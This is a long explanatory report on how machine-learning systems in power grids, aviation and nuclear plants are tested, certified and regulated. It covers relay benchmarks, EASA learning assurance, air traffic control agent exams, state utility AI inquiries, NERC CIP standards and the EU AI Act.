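Type-testing works because engineers can say in advance what the relay should do. A distance relay, for example, uses voltage and current to estimate the distance to a fault, and trips if the fault is within its zone. Testers can simulate faults just inside and just outside the zone's boundary and be fairly confident about the points between those they test. A neural network may have no clear boundary. If a manufacturer trains each relay on data from the line it will protect, every relay may also count as a new type.

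Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, argue that learned relays have no established basis for testing or certification. They propose that every study state seven things:

1. the protection task
2. the grid and the range of faults
3. the measurements available to the model
4. the time allowed for a decision
5. what the model must predict, and which samples count
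6. how the developers separated training from testing
7. the results, including where and how the model fails

Their earlier review of 119 studies shows why this is needed. Only 16% of the studies used real-world data, 82.5% gave no access to their data, and only 1.7% released code or models. More than half did not report the sampling frequency (how often the relay measures current and voltage). Many studies report near-perfect scores, but 99% on a simple line may be less impressive than 90% on a complicated network.

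Oelhaf and colleagues tested their framework on 9,022 simulated faults on a 90-kilovolt grid with eight relays. The models classified the type of fault or estimated its position on the line from 20 milliseconds of data, about one cycle of the current. Overlapping samples from the same simulated fault are nearly identical, so the researchers put all the samples from each fault in either the training set or the test set. The developers in Jiangsu do not appear to have taken this precaution.

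No fault was starting in almost 90% of the samples, so a model that always outputs "no new fault" would be nearly 90% accurate. The researchers therefore used a score that gives each type of fault equal weight, on which such a model gets about 0.09 out of 1. They then tested two learned models on clean measurements and on degraded ones, for example with added noise or distorted current readings.

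| Test | Neural network | Gradient-boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the fault, clean data (1 is perfect) | 0.991 | 0.745 |
| Naming the fault, worst degraded data | 0.959 | 0.274 |
| Average error in locating the fault, clean data | 10.2% of line length | 14.8% |
| Average error in locating the fault, worst degraded data | 24.4% | 20.6% |

The neural network located faults more accurately on clean data but less accurately in the hardest test with degraded data. A utility that chose a model by its score on clean data could therefore pick the one that performs worse with faulty sensors. Restricting the network to measurements from the two ends of one line nearly doubled its location error but hardly affected how well it identified the type of fault.

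A conventional method that used measurements from both ends of the line had a location error of 2.7% once its readings had settled. On a 50-kilometre line, that is 1.4 km, compared with about 5 km for the neural network. The comparison favours the conventional method, because the researchers gave it the line's electrical properties and the identity of the faulty line. But a utility normally knows the properties of its own lines, so a relay could often have this information.

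A tiny error rate per sample can still produce frequent false alarms. The neural network wrongly reported a fault in 3 of 117,286 samples taken before the fault began, or 0.0026%. At that rate, a relay that checked a new sample every 5 milliseconds would raise a false alarm about every three minutes. A real relay would normally wait for several readings to agree before tripping, and Oelhaf and colleagues warn against treating their figure as the chance of a false trip. To estimate that chance, they would have to test the complete relay.

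They would also have to test it on harmless events that look like faults, such as the brief surge of current that a large transformer draws when it is switched on. The simulations contained no such surges and covered only one grid layout. The samples were also selected using the exact start time of each fault, which a working relay would not have.

The framework is therefore a way to make studies comparable, and Oelhaf and colleagues say it does not certify a model for deployment. They suggest that a utility or manufacturer fix the task and the time limit before developing a model, then set pass marks for normal, degraded and critical conditions, and keep a record for each version. This would bring the testing of learned relays closer to type-testing, but people would still have to agree on the pass marks.

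Machine learning is easier to justify for some relay functions than for others. Among existing applications, PSRC lists a neural network that works after the relay has disconnected one of a line's three phases. The other two phases can keep a weak arc burning at the fault, and reconnecting too early will fail. The network detects whether the arc has gone out, which helps decide when to reconnect. Conventional methods still make the original decision to disconnect. PSRC's criteria for accepting such systems include gradual introduction, tests of the main risks and a backup in case of failure.

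### What functional-safety standards say about AI

IEC 61508 acknowledges that testing alone cannot establish the highest levels of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the part on software highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level, but another part states that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. The standard therefore relies heavily on the development process, in which engineers write requirements, trace each one through the design and code, and use stricter methods at higher SILs.

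A neural network fits badly into this process, because no line of code or group of parameters corresponds to a requirement such as "never exceed 1.07 times the nominal voltage". The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 contains little about AI. Its table of software design techniques lists AI fault correction as not recommended for SIL 2, 3 or 4. That entry covers a narrow use and predates most current machine learning, so it neither clearly bans a learned controller nor explains how to approve one.

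ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI inside a safety function, AI-controlled equipment guarded by a conventional safety function, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first under existing standards and the second with additional methods, but no adequate set of methods is known for the third. The document is a technical report, so it gives guidance and contains no requirements that a supplier could certify a product against.

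A follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements but was still a draft in 2025. As a technical specification, it would rank below a full international standard.

Even a finished specification would apply to only some of the systems on a grid. SILs are for safety functions, so they do not fit a solar forecast or a tool that proposes switching plans. They also cover only dangerous failures, and engineers who apply them usually assume that shutting down is safe. On a grid that assumption can be wrong, because a relay that trips unnecessarily can help start a blackout.

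The second use in TR 5469 is currently the most practical for a learned controller. The utility gives the safety function to a conventional guard and claims a SIL only for that guard. If the guard acts only occasionally, the statistical part of the evidence for SIL 2 would be 299 demands without a failure. The utility could then retrain the controller without repeating those tests, provided the new version cannot put the grid into a state the guard was not designed to handle.

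## Approval before use in aviation and nuclear power

In aviation and nuclear power, a regulator has to accept a safety-related system before anyone operates it, whereas a utility can be the only judge of the evidence it collects about a learned system. Aviation and nuclear regulators are still deciding how to approve systems that use machine learning, and aviation has got further.

### Learning assurance, step by step

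For conventional aircraft software, engineers show that every part of the code traces back to a written requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that this does not work for a learned model because a machine produces the detailed design and people cannot follow it directly.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has an alternative called learning assurance, in which developers present evidence about the data, the training and the finished model. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, which goes down from requirements to code and back up through testing. In a 2020 project on neural networks, EASA and its partner changed the V to a W because developers test a learned model twice, once after training and again on the equipment that will run it.

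Suppose a company wants approval for a camera system that finds the runway and helps a pilot line up with it. The main steps would be as follows.

1. State the conditions of use. The company might specify daylight, at least 5 km of visibility and paved runways. It also states how large an error is tolerable and what the system does outside these conditions, such as switching itself off and alerting the pilot.

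2. Show that the data cover those conditions. With four kinds of light, five of weather, three runway surfaces and six ranges of distance, there are 360 combinations. A set of 100,000 images has about 278 for each combination on average, but it may have none of a wet concrete runway at dusk. The company has to find such gaps, fill them and check that people labelled the images correctly.

3. Verify the trained model. The company tests it on images that it kept out of training and reports the results for each condition separately. It also adds disturbances, such as glare or dirt on the lens, to see how quickly performance falls.

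4. Verify the model again on the target hardware. Developers often train with very precise numbers and then round them so that the model fits a small chip. If the chip stores values between −1 and 1 in steps of 1/127, a parameter of 0.1234 becomes 0.1260. Thousands of such changes could alter a borderline result, and a slower chip could deliver the right answer too late.

The aircraft's ordinary safety assessment still applies to the whole system. After approval, someone also has to watch for worsening performance and for data that no longer match the stated conditions.

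The amount of evidence needed for approval depends partly on how much authority the system has. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes four levels of authority. The grid examples in the table match these levels approximately.

| EASA level | What the AI does | Similar use on a grid or in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | A program that tidies archived meter data |
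| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | The Quartz solar forecast |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Google's cooling control |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A voltage controller that nobody watches |

EASA also considers how much damage an error could do and whether anyone would catch it. The agency suggests that a tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool has to meet a standard that matches the risk.

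Applied to grid software, this rule would require approval for Dynamic Reserve Setting even though it only gives advice, because nobody can verify its reserve recommendation for a given night before that night is over. A power-flow calculation that shares a switching tool's forecast and network model would not count as a fully independent check on that tool. EASA also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and wants developers to show that the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

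### Rules that are still drafts

EASA has not finished turning these ideas into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reported that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and that a second, due in 2026, would apply the specifications to each area of aviation. EASA's list of recent work for a September 2026 conference included a proposed third issue of its guidance, dated 3 June, but no second rulemaking proposal.

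The industry standard is late too. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on the standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. A first ballot in 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but its EUROCAE web page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

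The first edition will also be narrow. Aviation grades functions from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The 2025 draft goes no higher than level C, where a failure could significantly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload, and sets equivalent limits for ground equipment. Developers cannot use the standard for functions that the hazard assessment grades higher. The draft also covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and does not allow the model to keep learning in service.

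Britain's solar forecast and reserve model both use supervised learning, so they would meet the limit on technique. The reinforcement-learning agent in Jiangsu would not. The imitation-learning version probably would, even though the two failed in almost the same number of test cases. The limit on criticality would protect a grid better than the limit on technique.

The first edition does not cover human factors or information security, and the committee is preparing separate reports on them. Another report, on reinforcement learning, has a target date of mid-2027.

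### An exam for air traffic control software

NATS, which provides most of Britain's air traffic control, runs Project Bluebird with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The partners built a digital twin of the airspace over England, where they train software agents to direct aircraft and put them through demanding tests before any live use.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave two agents exams from the first course that trainee controllers take. Each agent handled three simulated half-hour exercises while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A certified assessor then decided the final grades. The team left out radio communication and human factors. The table shows the grades for the other four skills, where "pass" means satisfactory and "fail" means unsatisfactory.

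| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A candidate has to pass in every skill, so both agents failed overall. Both kept aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, as the course requires. But trainees must also give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller never speaks to the pilots again. For example, if two aircraft are converging at the same height and the controller plans to turn one in two minutes, a radio failure could lead to a collision. A safe controller would first put one aircraft 1,000 feet below the other. The assessor found six cases in which Hawk had failed to ensure separation in this way, and one unsafe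 instruction.

A computer that counted only actual losses of separation would have given both agents the top safety score. The N-1 rule follows the same reasoning as the standard applied to trainees, but the Jiangsu trial did not score its agent on that rule.

The exam seems fairly reliable. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some performed by trainees and some by software, and their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). They agreed as closely about the software as about the trainees. It is less certain that Hawk's better grades in August reflect general progress. Its developers had revised it using the assessor's comments, and the retest appears to have used the same three exercises, so some changes may have fitted Hawk to those exercises.

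These results do not measure the reliability of machine learning, because Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts and Falcon uses an optimisation program. The digital twin does use a learned model to predict how aircraft will climb and turn, so it needs its own evidence. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out the claims that this evidence would have to support. Keane, Pepper and colleagues do not yet consider the twin assured for its intended uses.

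In an interview for CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS attributes one agent's failure to a lack of processing power. The team had to limit how far ahead the agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time, and its long-term planning suffered. EASA's second round of verification should expose this sort of problem, because an agent may perform well on a research computer but worse on the machine that has to run it.

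NATS already uses the twin to assess applicants for controller jobs. According to Aerospace America, the partners planned a 2026 experiment that would give an agent live data on real aircraft. Keane and colleagues call this a shadow trial, meaning the agent would not direct the traffic.

A newer American system is closer to daily operations. In September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began limited use of SMART around Washington, D.C. This AI tool forecasts congestion and suggests changes to routes and schedules. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the 12-year contract is worth nearly $876 million and that the tool is meant to reduce delays, not to improve safety. FAA staff are supposed to review every suggestion, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

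In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), Don Beyer, a congressman whose district includes one of the three airports in the pilot program, objects to testing an "unproven" system on his constituents. The developer's chief executive replies that the system never makes a decision. That is reassuring only if traffic managers have time to examine its suggestions and reject bad ones often enough. The FAA both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, so its approval of its own tools is less independent than its approval of a Boeing or Airbus aircraft.

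### Principles and a search tool in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators have published much less detail about how they would approve a learned system. In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American regulators issued a 27-page paper of joint principles for AI. The paper, summarised in Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*, recommends managing each system according to its autonomy and the consequences if it fails. It also covers human factors, the design of the surrounding system, and maintenance from development through to use.

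These are sensible topics, but the three regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC) state that the paper contains neither requirements nor guidance. A plant owner could not use it to find out how much testing would be enough. EASA's drafts at least describe the evidence a developer should prepare.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been preparing to review AI applications rather than setting a standard for them. The NRC's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* describes a workshop its staff held on whether existing rules suit AI. The next workshop in the series was also for discussion and included updates on the agency's strategy.

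In the meantime, existing nuclear rules apply. The owner of a US plant has to assess proposed changes to equipment and procedures against the safety analysis behind the plant's licence. If a change could create a type of accident that the analysis does not cover, the owner needs the NRC's permission first. An owner who wanted a neural network to adjust reactor controls would therefore have to make a detailed case, and there is no agreed method for doing so.

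The best-known use of generative AI at an American nuclear plant avoids this difficulty. In late 2024 the utility PG&E announced Neutron Enterprise, a document-search system for Diablo Canyon, its 2,256 MW plant in California. The system converts scanned pages into text and, like CAISO's Genie, uses retrieval-augmented generation to help staff search them. The American Nuclear Society's *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* reports that it should cut searches from hours to seconds. In The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025), PG&E's Maureen Zawalick said that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year on such searches. She called the system a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker".

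Keeping the system away from plant controls removes the most direct way it could cause an accident. The system can still mislead someone who works on the controls, for example by summarising an old version of a maintenance procedure. Staff can guard against this by opening the original document and checking that it is current before they start work. Executives at PG&E and the software's developer told Utility Dive that the system could eventually have a more direct role in plant operations. If that happens, the plant would need to assess it again, because showing that a search tool saves time does little to show that its advice is safe to follow.

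### What approval achieves and what it costs

Requiring approval before use produces evidence about a system while its failures do little harm. Bluebird's agents failed an exam in a simulator, and the assessor's comments showed the developers what to fix. In a system that relies on incident reports, the same weakness might first appear when a pilot's radio fails. The aviation draft also keeps learned models out of functions where one error could kill many people. Nuclear plants have started by using the models for work with documents.

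Regulators are only partly responsible for this caution. Bluebird's agents were not good enough to use, with or without approval, and companies have their own reasons to avoid a crash or a reactor accident.

Approval can also fail. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX with conventional software that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A regulator depends heavily on what the manufacturer discloses and on its own staff asking the right questions, which is harder when few of them have worked on the technology.

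The delay is a serious drawback. Aviation's joint committee will have taken about seven years to produce a first edition that excludes the most critical functions and most newer techniques. The nuclear regulators say that AI could help manage risks and keep workers out of hazardous areas, according to World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector*. EASA also accepts that some applications could improve safety in ways that conventional methods cannot.

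Britain's solar forecast, Quartz, gives a rough idea of what a grid might lose by waiting for approval. Quartz reduced the number of days with an error of 1,000 MW from about 84 a year to 18, so a three-year delay would have left NESO with nearly 200 more such days. Reserve covers most errors of that size, but extra reserve costs money. A slow approval process makes much more sense for a closed-loop voltage controller, where a mistake could cause a blackout and the known benefit is a small reduction in power losses.

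### What a grid could adopt

A system operator could use most of learning assurance without waiting for a new regulator. The operator could define the conditions in which a model may run, check whether the training data cover them, and switch to the fallback when conditions fall outside them. It could also retest each model on the control room's own computers. Bluebird's approach would transfer well too, since control room staff already train on simulators. Experienced instructors could test a switching or voltage agent on exercises its developers have never seen, and mark it down for leaving the grid exposed to the next failure.

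One aircraft certification also covers many identical units, an advantage that most grid software lacks. Suppose the evidence for a learned system costs £6 million. A manufacturer with 600 identical aircraft spends £10,000 on each, while a system operator with one control room pays the full amount. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, the fleet also provides 1.8 million hours of experience a year, compared with 8,760 from the control room. A fault found in one aircraft can then be corrected in all of them.

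Approving a single design could work for car chargers, inverters or relays that all run the same fixed model. It fits a voltage agent poorly, because the agent learns from one network, and that network changes whenever the operator builds a line or takes one out of service.

Approval can still work when units are not identical. Many nuclear plants differ from one another, and regulators license each one. Air traffic controllers take a common basic course and then qualify separately for the airspace where they will work. A grid regulator could similarly examine a supplier's development method once, then require each operator to test the trained model on its own network.

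Frequent retraining would need a further rule, since no regulator could review a new model every day. That rule could be based on the American nuclear rule on plant changes. The regulator could approve the tests, the pass marks and the limits on what the model may do, and let the operator install any retrained version that passes. The operator would need further permission before widening those limits, giving the model control of more equipment or removing the person who approves its actions.

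## The rules for AI in electricity

Electricity regulators are mostly at an earlier stage with AI than aviation regulators. Several American states are still trying to find out which AI systems utilities use, and have not decided whether any should need approval. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq (2026), no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations by August 2026. The binding rules for software on the North American grid are general standards on reliability and cyber security. The EU has a law on AI itself, but its duties for grid systems do not begin until December 2027.

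### New York's inventory

On 17 September 2026, the New York State Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies and procedures. They must file the first list within 60 days, by around 16 November, and then report twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*.

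Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* quotes the order's definition of an AI system. It covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives people have set, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A 2020 US federal law uses the same wording.

This definition is very broad. It covers solar forecasts, which make predictions, reserve models, which make recommendations, and Google's cooling control, which makes decisions. It would also cover TenneT's GridOptions, which uses no machine learning. Read literally, it even covers a simple overcurrent relay, because tripping a line counts as a decision that serves an objective chosen by an engineer. Listing thousands of relays would make the few important entries hard to find, so utilities will probably leave such equipment out. But if utilities leave out different equipment, the Commission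 cannot compare their lists. Officials told WXXI News that they will look at the type of AI, such as machine learning or generative AI, which should help them sort the entries.

The Commission names seven weaknesses of AI systems: hallucinations, algorithmic bias, lack of transparency, threats to data privacy, misconfiguration, cyber attacks and "functional brittleness". A functionally brittle system works well in familiar conditions and fails in others, as a forecast may after a distribution shift. Amazon attributed the outage involving its coding tool to misconfiguration.

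The known uses in New York are fairly modest. Utilities use AI to predict outages and electricity use, and the New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone images to manage trees near its lines. Con Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and spotting possible equipment faults. None of these uses, as described, involves software operating the grid without a person's approval. The inventory may reveal others.

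The Commission will judge the utilities' procedures against "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks", which test how a utility manages AI rather than how well its systems perform. A utility could have an excellent written policy on monitoring and still use a demand forecast that has been getting worse for months. The Commission would discover this only if it also asked for the forecast's errors. The Commission plans to use what it learns to decide what further regulation the state needs.

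### Connecticut and Arizona

Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, have petitioned the state's utility regulator for a similar review. Their petition cites statements by the power companies Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools (Keller, 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). Tong says that utilities are certainly using AI but that the public cannot find out how much.

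The petition asks for details of each system, the level of human oversight and the rules for its use, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*. It covers customer services, operations, metering and maintenance technology in power plants. It also asks about outside suppliers, and the answers could show whether several utilities depend on the same one.

Arizona started first. One of its regulators, Lea Márquez Peterson, opened an inquiry on 24 March 2026, and the state's commission held a workshop on 21 October, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *AI in Utility Operations Workshop Highlights* (2026). The inquiry covers planning and forecasting, storm response and equipment purchases. EEPower's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026) describes the commission as "directing" utilities to respond, but the commission's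 announcement, *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026), only requests that they take part.

| State | What has happened | Do utilities have to answer? |
|---|---|---|
| New York | The regulator issued an order in September 2026 | Yes, within 60 days and then twice a year |
| Connecticut | Two state offices petitioned the regulator in October 2026 | Only if the regulator orders them to |
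| Arizona | A commissioner opened an inquiry in March 2026 | No, the commission has asked them to |

Arizona's announcement is mostly about the efficiency AI could bring to utilities and their customers, while Connecticut's petition is mostly about risk. New York's order is likely to produce a more useful record, because a utility answering a voluntary request about benefits has little reason to describe a tool that failed its trial.

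State commissions also decide which costs a utility may recover from its customers, which affects how the utility maintains a learned system. American utilities usually earn a return on capital investment but only recover their running expenses. EEPower argues that this encourages them to buy their own computers even when a cloud service would suit customers better. It proposes treating the installation of an AI system as an investment, and retraining and monitoring as recurring maintenance. Without such an arrangement, a utility could profit from installing a model but have much less incentive to keep checking it.

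### What the North American standards require

NERC writes the mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid, and FERC approves and enforces them in the United States. Some cover operations, including the half-hourly assessments described earlier, while the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover security. FERC calls the CIP standards "results-based" because they let each company choose the technology and method it uses to comply.

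A company's obligations depend on what an attacker could do through the system. Under a test in NERC's glossary, a computer is subject to the core CIP requirements if, roughly, its loss or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A voltage controller that acts every five minutes would meet this test, but a forecast of the next day's sunshine normally would not, even if a bad forecast led the operator to buy too little reserve for that evening.

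Suppose a utility wants to install a learned voltage controller in its control centre. Mondaq's article lists three CIP standards that would apply to it:

1. CIP-005 requires an electronic security perimeter. The utility has to put the controller behind a defined boundary and control every connection that crosses it, including the supplier's.

2. CIP-007 covers the day-to-day security of the system. The utility has to close network ports it does not need, install security patches, guard against malicious code and manage passwords.

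3. CIP-010 covers changes. Staff have to authorise and document changes to the software, and check that a change has not weakened the security controls. They also have to look for vulnerabilities regularly.

These rules suit software that changes a few times a year. The law firm warns that companies may struggle to meet them when a model changes often or runs with little human oversight. The voltage agent in Jiangsu was updated twice a week, or 104 times a year. If each update took three hours of authorisation, checks and paperwork, one controller would need 312 hours a year, and a model retrained daily would need 1,095.

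The utility could reduce this burden by retraining less often, but the model might then fall behind changes on the grid. It could also argue that the program has stayed the same and that the new parameters are just data, like an updated list of line limits. That would avoid most of the paperwork but leave changes in the model's behaviour unchecked. It would be better to put the retraining process itself under change control and have software run and log the same checks on every new version.

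Even full compliance with CIP-010 would leave open the main question of whether a retrained controller works as well as before, because the standard is about whether a change has made the system easier to attack. A retrained controller could pass every check on ports, passwords and patches and still set worse voltages than the version it replaced. EEPower suggests that utilities log each retraining with the same discipline they already apply to relay settings. This would at least let an investigator find out which version was running when something went wrong.

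The standards also fit badly with software that runs on someone else's computers. Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* says the people who drafted the CIP definitions never considered that a company might run its systems off its own site. Kroposki's slides on eGridGPT say the standards allow no cloud services, which is a slight overstatement. Since January 2024, a revised standard has made it easier to keep protected information about grid systems in the cloud, though Energy Central says companies make only modest use of this.

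NERC is considering a "100-series" of CIP standards for cloud and third-party systems, which Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes as a parallel and more flexible model. Any such change could take years. In March 2026, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised standards to accommodate virtualization, which lets one physical computer run several simulated ones and had been used in ordinary data centres for well over a decade.

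### NERC's roadmap for cyber security

NERC published a plan for updating the CIP standards in January 2026. "The operating environment is evolving faster than the scope and cadence of standards development", NERC's Soo Jin Kim told the American Public Power Association. To prepare the plan, staff from NERC and its six regional bodies listed risks, estimated the likelihood and impact of each, looked for gaps in the existing controls, and surveyed the industry (Buchanan, 2026, *CIP Roadmap*).

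AI was one of the new technologies NERC set out to examine, but survey respondents ranked "Targeting of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools and Capabilities" 18th out of 21 risks. Attacks through suppliers came first, the compromise of cloud systems eighth and slow regulation 20th. Small differences in rank mean little, because the survey had only 88 responses and 43 of them complained about the number of risks to assess.

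The wording of the AI entry matters more than its rank, because the entry concerns attacks on AI tools and none of the other 20 covers a learned system that fails without an attacker. This is reasonable for a security plan, but other standards would have to cover a forecasting model that becomes less accurate over time or a switching tool that proposes an unsafe arrangement.

None of the recommendations in Buchanan's slides is specifically about AI, though several would affect it. NERC has given higher priority to the project on third-party cloud services and asked for comments by 21 August 2026. It plans guidance on checking suppliers' claims about their own security. It also wants stronger login checks for people who connect remotely to "low-impact" systems, each of which could do little damage to the grid on its own.

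FERC has noted that most of the grid's cyber systems are in this low-impact class and face fewer requirements. Georgoulis's *CIP Roadmap* reports that NERC found the grid increasingly depends on them. They include systems at smaller solar, wind and battery plants that have recently come under NERC's rules. Fifty solar plants of 40 MW each may all count as low-impact, but if they run the same learned controller, one bad update could affect 2,000 MW. NERC plans to study whether to extend basic controls, including configuration management, to more of these systems.

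### Voluntary guidance from CISA and Ofgem

The American cyber-security agency CISA and its Australian counterpart led work on guidance that deals with AI directly. They published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025 with agencies from several other countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance has four principles:

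1. Understand AI. Staff should learn how its risks differ from those of ordinary software and how its developers keep it secure.

2. Consider whether to use AI in the operation at all. The company should weigh the benefits against the risks, protect its operating data and find out what AI its suppliers have built into their products.

3. Establish governance and assurance. Named people should be responsible for the system, and the company should test it before and during use.

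4. Build in oversight and safety. People should be able to step in, and the system should fail safely.

For the voltage controller, the second principle would mean asking whether automatic reactor switching could do the job equally well. The fourth would mean showing that operators could take over while the generators still had reactive power to spare. These checks are useful, but the guidance is voluntary and sets no pass mark. It could become more influential if New York's regulators accept it as one of the frameworks they use to judge utilities.

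Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* in May 2025. It recommends that companies aim for AI that is safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable, and describes good practice in governance, risk management and staff skills. The guidance adds no legal duties, but companies such as NESO remain bound by their licences and by general law, whatever software they use. It does not require NESO to get Ofgem's permission before retraining its reserve model, or limit how often the model may recommend too little reserve.

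### Which grid systems the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts legal duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. According to Mondaq's article, power companies with European operations have to check whether their systems qualify as high-risk.

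A company that develops a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of its data, prepare technical documents and ensure that the system keeps logs. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it and so that it is appropriately accurate, robust and secure. The company that uses the system must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. A grid operator that builds a high-risk system for its own use has both sets of duties.

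The developer has to carry out a conformity assessment before the system enters service. For critical infrastructure, the developer can do this without an outside body, which makes the assessment weaker than approval in aviation or nuclear power.

The Act handles retraining better than the CIP standards do. A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. But if a system keeps learning in service, changes that the developer planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. A developer could therefore specify in advance how the model will retrain and within what limits. This approach resembles the American nuclear rule on plant changes.

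Deciding which grid systems are high-risk is difficult. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger property or people's health and safety. Its introductory text adds that in critical infrastructure, safety components directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for it to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. The table applies the 2024 wording to the kinds of system described earlier.

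| System | Is it AI under the Act? | Is it a safety component? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar forecast | Yes | Probably not, because reserve covers most errors and people use other information too | Not high-risk |
| Model that recommends reserve | Yes | Arguable, because too little reserve can lead to power cuts | Uncertain |
| Switching adviser with hand-written search rules | Doubtful | Arguable, if its purpose is to prevent overloads | Probably not high-risk |
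| Closed-loop learned voltage controller | Yes | Probably, because a failure could damage equipment or cause a blackout | High-risk |

The switching adviser may fall outside the Act because the Act's definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and the introductory text excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. GridOptions would therefore be AI in New York but perhaps not in the Netherlands, where TenneT uses it. If TenneT replaced the search with a neural network, the tool would clearly be AI, although the operator's task would hardly change. The developer could then argue for an exemption for systems that don't significantly affect decisions, such as those that only do preparatory work, but it would have to document its reasons.

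The Act defines a safety component to include any component whose failure endangers people or property. A learned protection relay would be the clearest case, since its only job is to protect equipment and people. Even the voltage controller's status is open to argument. Holding voltage within limits is part of the daily running of a grid, so a supplier could claim that the controller is necessary for the grid to function and is therefore not a safety component in the sense of the introductory text. But it would be strange to exempt the system with the most authority, and the Act's definition carries more legal weight than the introductory text.

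These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay may have a lasting effect, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already in service when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. A grid company that installs a voltage controller in 2027 could run it for years under this exemption, which routine retraining might not end.

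### Whether existing duties are enough

Many in the industry would say that electricity needs few new rules for AI because operators are already responsible for the results. If a line overloads or an operator misses a half-hourly assessment, the violation is the same whether a person, a conventional program or a neural network caused it. A company that may face a penalty has good reason to test its software, and its engineers know their own grid better than a regulator does. EEPower adds that detailed rules go out of date quickly, since AI changes within months and rulemaking takes years. The problems with the definitions of AI in New York and the EU support this view, because a rule about overloaded lines does not need such a definition.

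Mondaq's article leaves open whether a power company faces the same enforcement for a violation caused by an AI decision as for one caused by a person. NERC can penalise unintentional violations, but it considers whether the company reported the problem, cooperated and had a compliance programme. Courts might hold the AI supplier liable for a defective product, or the power company liable for poor testing, and ordinary insurance may exclude losses from AI. The power company could therefore remain responsible to its regulator while it argues for years with its supplier and insurer about who pays.

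Serious failures are also too rare for results to give much warning. Suppose 20 utilities each install a voltage controller that causes one serious failure every ten years on average. Each utility has about a 90% chance of getting through a given year without one, and would then reasonably conclude that its controller works well. Together, the utilities would have about two a year. A regulator that looked only at violations would learn of the problem after customers had lost power, and might not realise that the cases were connected.

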